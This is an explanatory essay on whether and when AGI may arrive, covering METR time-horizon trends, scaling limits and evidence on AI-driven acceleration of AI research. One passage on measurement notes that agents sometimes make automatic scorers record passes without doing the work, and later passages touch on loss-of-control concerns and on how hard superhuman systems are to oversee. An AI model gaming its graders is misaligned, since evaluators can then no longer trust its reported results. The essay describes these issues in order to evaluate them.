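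In November, two physicists also published work done with Astra. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a new mathematical approach to combining gravity with quantum theory, and Nathaniel Craig proposed a way to describe the known elementary particles on a grid of points in space and time. These proposals are closer to what Hassabis has in mind, but Inc. Russia reports that physicists are still debating the first and that Craig says his needs more research before anyone can use it.

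None of this passes the Einstein test. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and a person chose the line of attack. *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* quotes George Evangelopoulos's comment on the Navier–Stokes result that AI finds the needle after someone else has built the haystack and pointed out where to look. This understates Claude's part in the Riemann proof, which went beyond the mathematics Alpöge had mastered. But the proof, however inventive, is still deduction in Zahavy's terms, because it leads from accepted axioms to a statement someone had already written down.

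### Should people stop using the term?

Some critics conclude from these disputes that researchers should stop aiming for AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the word creates an illusion of consensus, because people who want different things appear to share a goal. They also warn that developers who promise a system that can do everything put off deciding what it should do, for whom, and how to test it, a problem they call "generality debt". They prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

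Defenders of the term can reply that people can judge which systems are closer to AGI even if its threshold is vague. No exact temperature separates warm water from hot, but people can still tell which of two baths is hotter. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so people who disagree about where AGI begins can still agree that GPT-5 is closer to it.

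People can disagree about which system is closer to AGI, as well as where AGI begins, when one system is better at mathematics and another is better at learning on the job. A research institute might choose the first and an employer the second. Vagueness also does more harm when something depends on a yes-or-no answer about AGI, as Microsoft's payments did and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project still does. For those purposes, a named test with a required score would work better than the word "AGI".

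## The case for AGI soon from measured trends

Under the more demanding definitions, the arrival date of AGI is still a forecast. Many people who expect it within a few years start from trends that researchers have already measured. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI companies spend more every year, which buys more compute.
2. More compute and better algorithms produce more capable models.
3. Measured ability has therefore risen steadily for years.
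4. The inputs can keep growing for at least a few more years.
5. Ability will therefore reach the human level soon.

The argument requires a scale that compares models with people, and a reason to expect the trend on that scale to continue. It doesn't require a theory of intelligence or a future breakthrough.

### How fast the inputs grow

Forecasters combine the inputs into a quantity they call effective compute. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the computation, a company's chips provide three times as much effective compute as before.

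growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of ten or more a year over the past decade, in an essay summarised by the Russian article *Что будет после AGI*. He estimates that compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year and the efficiency of training algorithms by a factor of 3 to 6. For these factors to multiply to ten, spending must also have grown by a factor of at least 1.1 to 2.2 a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated spending directly in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) and found that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1).

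Algorithmic progress is the least certain input, because researchers have to estimate how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new one. Over five years, the difference between a threefold and a sixfold yearly gain compounds to a factor of 32.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark scores are a poor way to track AI progress over the long term. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on a new benchmark, and that scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The scale rates each task by how long it takes a person, and each model by the length of task it completes half the time.

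METR first has people do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful testers' times. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation:

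p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals H. If H is 4 hours and b is 0.6, the model completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

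| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first five figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), through press reports collected in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). METR used a new set of tasks for the update, so the Astra figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

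The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. METR's original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Faisal reports 3.6 months from the November update. A later starting point captures recent changes better but leaves fewer models to fit, so a few unusual results can shift the estimate. METR also warns that the trend depends on the mix of tasks.

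### Projecting the trend to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. A model with a horizon that long could complete, half the time, a project that would keep a skilled person busy for the whole year. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. To grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 2,000 hours, the horizon has to increase by a factor of 167, which takes 7.4 doublings.

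| Doubling time | Time for 7.4 doublings | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 years | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | 2.5 years | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | 4.3 years | Mid-2030 |

The starting point matters less than the doubling time. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the doubling time is four months, starting at 66 hours would bring the date forward to late 2027, and starting at 5 hours would push it back to about the end of 2028.

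The result for Astra provides a rough check on the projection. For seven months after February 2026, the projection gives about 63 hours at the fastest rate, 40 at the middle rate and 24 at the slowest. The middle figure is about one working week, so Astra's result fits the four-month line. This makes the line more credible as a description of the past year, but the projection covers another two years.

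METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. METR has seen no sign of the trend slowing. But a curve that eventually flattens can look exponential at first, so a good fit so far can't rule out a slowdown before 2028.

### A broader index, and tests that wore out

The research institute Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

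score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that took different tests as long as other models' scores connect those tests. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also leads on a mathematics-only version of the index, but Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on software.

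The index can serve as a cross-check on METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. The top score rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, which by this rule means the time horizon doubled every four months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from the same models and the index includes many programming tests.

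Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

Two difficult tests also became too easy for the best models sooner than their makers had hoped. Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set in between, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same problems, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

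The other test is a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building as its hardest hacking challenge. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute's experts had underestimated the pace of progress in their own field by at least several months.

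Gregory Lewis doubts that such results can show how fast AI is improving. In *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), he argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. A rise from 5% to 98% may reflect a small improvement that was enough to solve many problems of similar difficulty. Similarly, increasing a time horizon from one hour to two may be harder or easier than increasing it from 1,000 hours to 2,000. This undermines claims that ability itself grows exponentially. Forecasters can still predict when models will complete year-long software projects without that claim, because hours of human work are meaningful to employers.

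### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and argues that reliability is the main weakness of today's AI. METR's time horizons shrink quickly when it requires a higher success rate. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model has a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be about two minutes.

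METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so greater reliability should follow the same trend with a delay. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 11 times as long as its 80% horizon. That gap is 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if each doubling takes four months. METR expects the pattern to hold at higher levels of reliability but hasn't measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

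Outside METR's tests, models remain inconsistent. ShellBench gives agents personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each one three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that the best performer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Some of these errands would take a person far less than a working week.

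### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself listed how these tasks differ from real jobs. None involves working with or competing against others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely do lasting damage. METR's human completion times also come from people new to the project. An employee who knows the code may finish a "12-hour" task in a fraction of that time.

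OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well agents did on real research work inside the company. Their estimated success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

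Naam uses this kind of data to argue that METR's chart is misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizon he would expect from the ECI is 33 times as long as OpenAI's. That gap is about five doublings, which would mean a delay of 20 months if the real-work horizon doubled every four months. Naam finds that this horizon, measured at 80% success, is growing much more slowly than the projections. If so, the delay gets longer every month.

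OpenAI's figures support the trend better at lower success rates. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered success by 11 percentage points. Success on the shorter tasks had risen by 23 points since March, about the gain expected if the horizon had doubled twice in those seven months. This is a rough calculation from estimated task lengths, and researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Still, it suggests that agents are getting better at long tasks about as fast as METR's trend implies, while remaining unreliable on short ones. The improvement matters more to a researcher who can discard failed attempts, while the unreliability matters more to an employer who wants to hand over a job and stop checking it.

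Models are weaker still when the work calls for judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

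Time horizons also leave out cost. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI get the same improvement for the same money. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models, all older than Astra. With larger budgets, people got more improvement for the same money.

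### At the top of the scale

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until the November update. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate its horizon, and the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks. That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the figure is.

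METR also had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January 2026 set, and relied on estimates for the others. Witkin adds that the testers were few and came largely from METR's own circles. If METR overestimates the human time for every task by the same factor, all the horizons are too long, but the doubling time stays the same and the projected date moves by a fixed number of months. If it overestimates long tasks more than short ones, the trend is too steep.

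The November update added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer. This raises the upper limit of what the test can measure, but estimating how long a task of several weeks takes is harder than timing one of several hours, and paying enough professionals to attempt it is expensive.

Cheating can change the results too. An agent may make the automatic scorer record a pass without doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide which results to change. With 31 long tasks, rescoring three of them changes the success rate on those tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, a 10-point change corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, though the effect on the whole fit would be smaller because it also includes shorter tasks. Counting every run that involved cheating as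 a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Even the success of more compute has a discouraging side. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looks at the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which relate compute to a model's error at predicting text:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

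Halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Supporters of scaling reply that small reductions in this error have come with large gains in useful ability. They can add that time horizons doubled every few months despite these poor returns, so the trend already reflects them. But this second point holds only if the inputs keep growing exponentially.

Suppose spending stopped growing in February 2026, while compute per dollar improved 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold. Effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year instead of tenfold, which is 2.2 doublings instead of 3.3. At the four-month rate, the horizon doubles three times a year. If that rate slowed in proportion to effective compute, the horizon would double about every six months and reach 2,000 hours in late 2029 instead of mid-2028. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need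 compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Money must eventually limit the growth of training runs. If costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the successor to a $1 billion run today would cost about $80 billion in five years. Companies can pay for that only if revenue or investors' confidence grows too. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues studied the physical limits and concluded that a training run with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would probably be feasible by 2030, with electric power and chip production as the tightest constraints. They estimated that it would require hundreds of billions of dollars.

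Text may run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train on video, model-written text and problems whose answers a computer can check. Such problems work well for mathematics and programming but help less in fields where people disagree about what a good answer is, so a shortage of text could make models' abilities more uneven.

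METR looked for signs of these limits inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident in this conclusion, which had changed several times as it learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The 12-month period also covers only three doublings at the four-month rate.

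In the same investigation, METR was sure that faster growth in training compute was not the reason Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025. If Marcus is right that much of the industry's recent progress comes from code interpreters and harnesses, larger training budgets alone don't guarantee that the trend will continue, though developers can keep improving those tools too.

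### From software projects to AGI

If the projection is right, a model will reach 2,000 hours in 2028. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, so the model would have to work through a single project equivalent to a year of work, finding new problems as it solved old ones. Forecasters who treat this ability as a sign of AGI reason that it requires planning, memory and the ability to correct mistakes.

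Even so, the result would not establish AGI under any of the definitions described earlier. Chatbots with time horizons of a few minutes already met the most lenient definition, open-ended language ability, so a longer horizon adds nothing to that claim. A model that finished a long project with the help of written notes could still score zero for storing memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. METR's tasks don't involve other people, so they reveal little about social cognition, one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. The charter's standard covers most economically valuable work, of which programming is a small part. Chollet's measure would also take into account the practice that went into training, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

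Skill may spread to other fields, but perhaps after a long delay. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied similar methods to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind, which is more than two years at the four-month rate, and longer if progress there is slower. Software is also a special case because it is a large part of the work that produces better AI.

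## The case for AGI soon from AI that improves AI

The dates projected from time horizons assume that progress continues at a steady rate. If AI took over AI research, progress would speed up, and AGI could arrive sooner and more suddenly than projected. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months.

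### From Good's machine to a loop

In 1965, I. J. Good published an argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design an even better one, and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this idea.

The version that researchers discuss today starts with models that help with AI research, as agents at AI companies already do when they write code and run experiments. That work leads to a better training method, the company uses it to train a better model, and the new model does more of the next round of research. This loop doesn't need a machine that is better than people at everything, so it can begin before AGI exists, and it may produce AGI.

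Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's word "unquestionably". Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and if the difficulty grows faster than the AI's ability, progress slows even when machines do all the research. They therefore distinguish automating research from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

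### How long each doubling takes

The standard model of the loop tracks software efficiency, which doubles when a new method needs half as much compute for the same result. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Better methods cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

In the model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort doubles too. Then:

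time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The formula combines two effects. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI researchers now do that research twice as fast. If r is above 1, the gain in speed outweighs the extra research, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

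| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 1.7 years |

With r = 1.25, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would take only 46 months, about 7.7 times as long as the first one. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so the process slows down even though people are no longer involved.

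Software efficiency can't keep doubling forever. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. So r must eventually fall below 1, and the size of the explosion depends on how many doublings happen first. Ten doublings would make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

### Estimates of r

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher but very uncertain values for some other kinds of software. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and about 0.6 times as long at the top.

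The range is wide because the data are poor. Cunningham and colleagues show that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They collect estimates of both. Efficiency has grown by a factor of 3 to 10 a year in the broadest studies. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025, and the stock of AI chips by about 3.3.

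Small differences in these figures can move r from above 1 to below it. Threefold efficiency growth a year is 1.58 doublings. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with staff, it doubled 1.32 times and r is 1.2. If it grew 3.3-fold, in line with chips, it doubled 1.72 times and r is 0.92. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, r would be 1.9 even with research effort growing in line with chips. The historical record therefore can't yet show whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

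### Experiments need chips

The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But to find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it. A company can copy an AI researcher in moments, but to run more experiments it has to buy and install chips and find the electricity to power them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If OpenAI had 100 times as many researchers but the same chips, most of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

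Supporters of the explosion argument answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, stop bad runs early and test ideas on small models first. Testing on small models helps only if the results carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training methods had improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. This suggests that some of the most valuable improvements barely show up in experiments on small models.

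In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers' labour can replace experimental compute, using changes in the cost of each. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, better AI researchers would soon make little progress without more chips, and AI could improve AI only as fast as chips were produced. Revenue from better AI could pay for more chips, but that feedback is slower.

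### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 the performance of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Infobae reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

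The estimate depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's comparable benchmark figure is higher, at 1.9, because it includes the newer internal models.

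METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration and credited AI, but its reasons for crediting AI are harder to check. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not account for why it lasted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

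AI's role was probably smaller when the acceleration began. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's view that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic denied that AI help explained the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, and said the gains it could identify came from human research, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* by forecastingaifutures. Todd similarly calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI wasn't making researchers productive enough to explain the jump.

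The doubling may also partly reflect how it was measured. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to grade, where AI has improved most, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. People also still run the research. METR heard at Anthropic that AI mainly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although staff described "signs of life", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

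### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures than METR's doubling. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an earlier poll, from March 2026, in which 130 research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. It also reports that engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain.

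Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he found that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, although they thought they were working three times as fast. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

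Even accurate reports of individual productivity gains would not show how fast a company is progressing. Suppose AI did 80% of all research work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed. Research would then go five times as fast, and making the AI better at its 80% wouldn't speed it up further. People can become 12 times as productive at the tasks they give to AI while the company is still slowed by waiting for experiments to finish or for managers to decide which ideas to pursue.

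Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as therandomarchivist notes in *2027*, and about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The index doesn't measure whether that work produced better models, so the rise could go with a large or a small change in the pace of AI progress.

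### Anthropic's threshold

In its safety policy, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By the time AI reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

Anthropic's assessments of how close it was to the threshold have changed quickly. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a small staff survey and left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but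 thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The statement to investors is therefore partly a forecast, and doesn't confirm that any released model has doubled the pace.

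### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to make the next one come sooner. A company that doubled its pace of AI research once and then stayed at the new speed would not meet that condition. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived.

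If each point makes research 9% more productive, the 16-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would make it about four times as productive. At 15% a point, research would have to become more than nine times as productive. The 9% figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it may be too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they published in September, seven weeks before METR reported its findings. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun but could begin soon.

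AI could also speed up progress only temporarily. If training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI researchers make one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stays there until they improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where an idea may need an expensive test.

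The same unevenness could keep an explosion from producing AGI. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI, such as programming and designing experiments. A system might become extremely good at these but remain poor at understanding people or learning a job over several months. It would then fail the test of ten human abilities proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, and it might have little effect on most occupations. People who expect the loop to lead to AGI have to assume either that better research methods would improve those other abilities too, or that automated researchers would discover how to add them.

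### Evidence from elsewhere

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One reason for caution is that Naam analyzed OpenAI's own task data and found that reliable performance on real research work was improving much more slowly than benchmark scores.

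According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it released to the public to get that rating. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant that a model helped about as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next rating, "Critical", was for models that could fully automate AI research or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time.

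Google has made a similar claim without publishing a measurement. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that models increasingly help develop their successors and that this has led to the recent jump in the company's results. Business Standard reports that he also promised to keep people in charge of the process, citing concerns about losing control.

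Independent researchers have found it harder to get good research out of AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than the ones behind the latest claims. Still, the study tested whether experts would accept the finished research, which lines of code and staff surveys don't measure.

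Some researchers think AI will overcome this weakness soon. In September 2026 a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects of several months. Extrapolating time horizons with a four-month doubling time gives a similar date, but both forecasts extend recent trends, so their agreement adds little evidence.

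Companies could also slow the loop deliberately. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". He announced the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Anthropic had recently trained three models in about four months, so two weeks is a noticeable part of each cycle. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether it is following the rule.

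### Four routes past the human level

AI may advance far beyond people without the intelligence explosion that Good described. In a November 2026 essay, Genewein of Google DeepMind considers how AI might develop from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), drawing on *From AGI to ASI*, a longer report by Google DeepMind (2026).

Genewein describes four routes. Developers could keep scaling up models, data and compute, or find a new approach that fixes weaknesses such as the lack of continual learning. They could also organise very large numbers of AGI agents into something like a company or a scientific community. The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, which can work through training data as well as code. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself.

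Each route has obstacles. Scaling may run short of good data, scientific breakthroughs are unpredictable, and large groups of agents may spread errors or lose time coordinating. Self-improvement may slow because later gains take more effort (r below 1), or go wrong if the system misjudges its results. Mediafax adds that people may struggle to check the performance of systems that already surpass them. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of chess and Go determine who has won, but there is no such rule for judging a new theory or a business plan.

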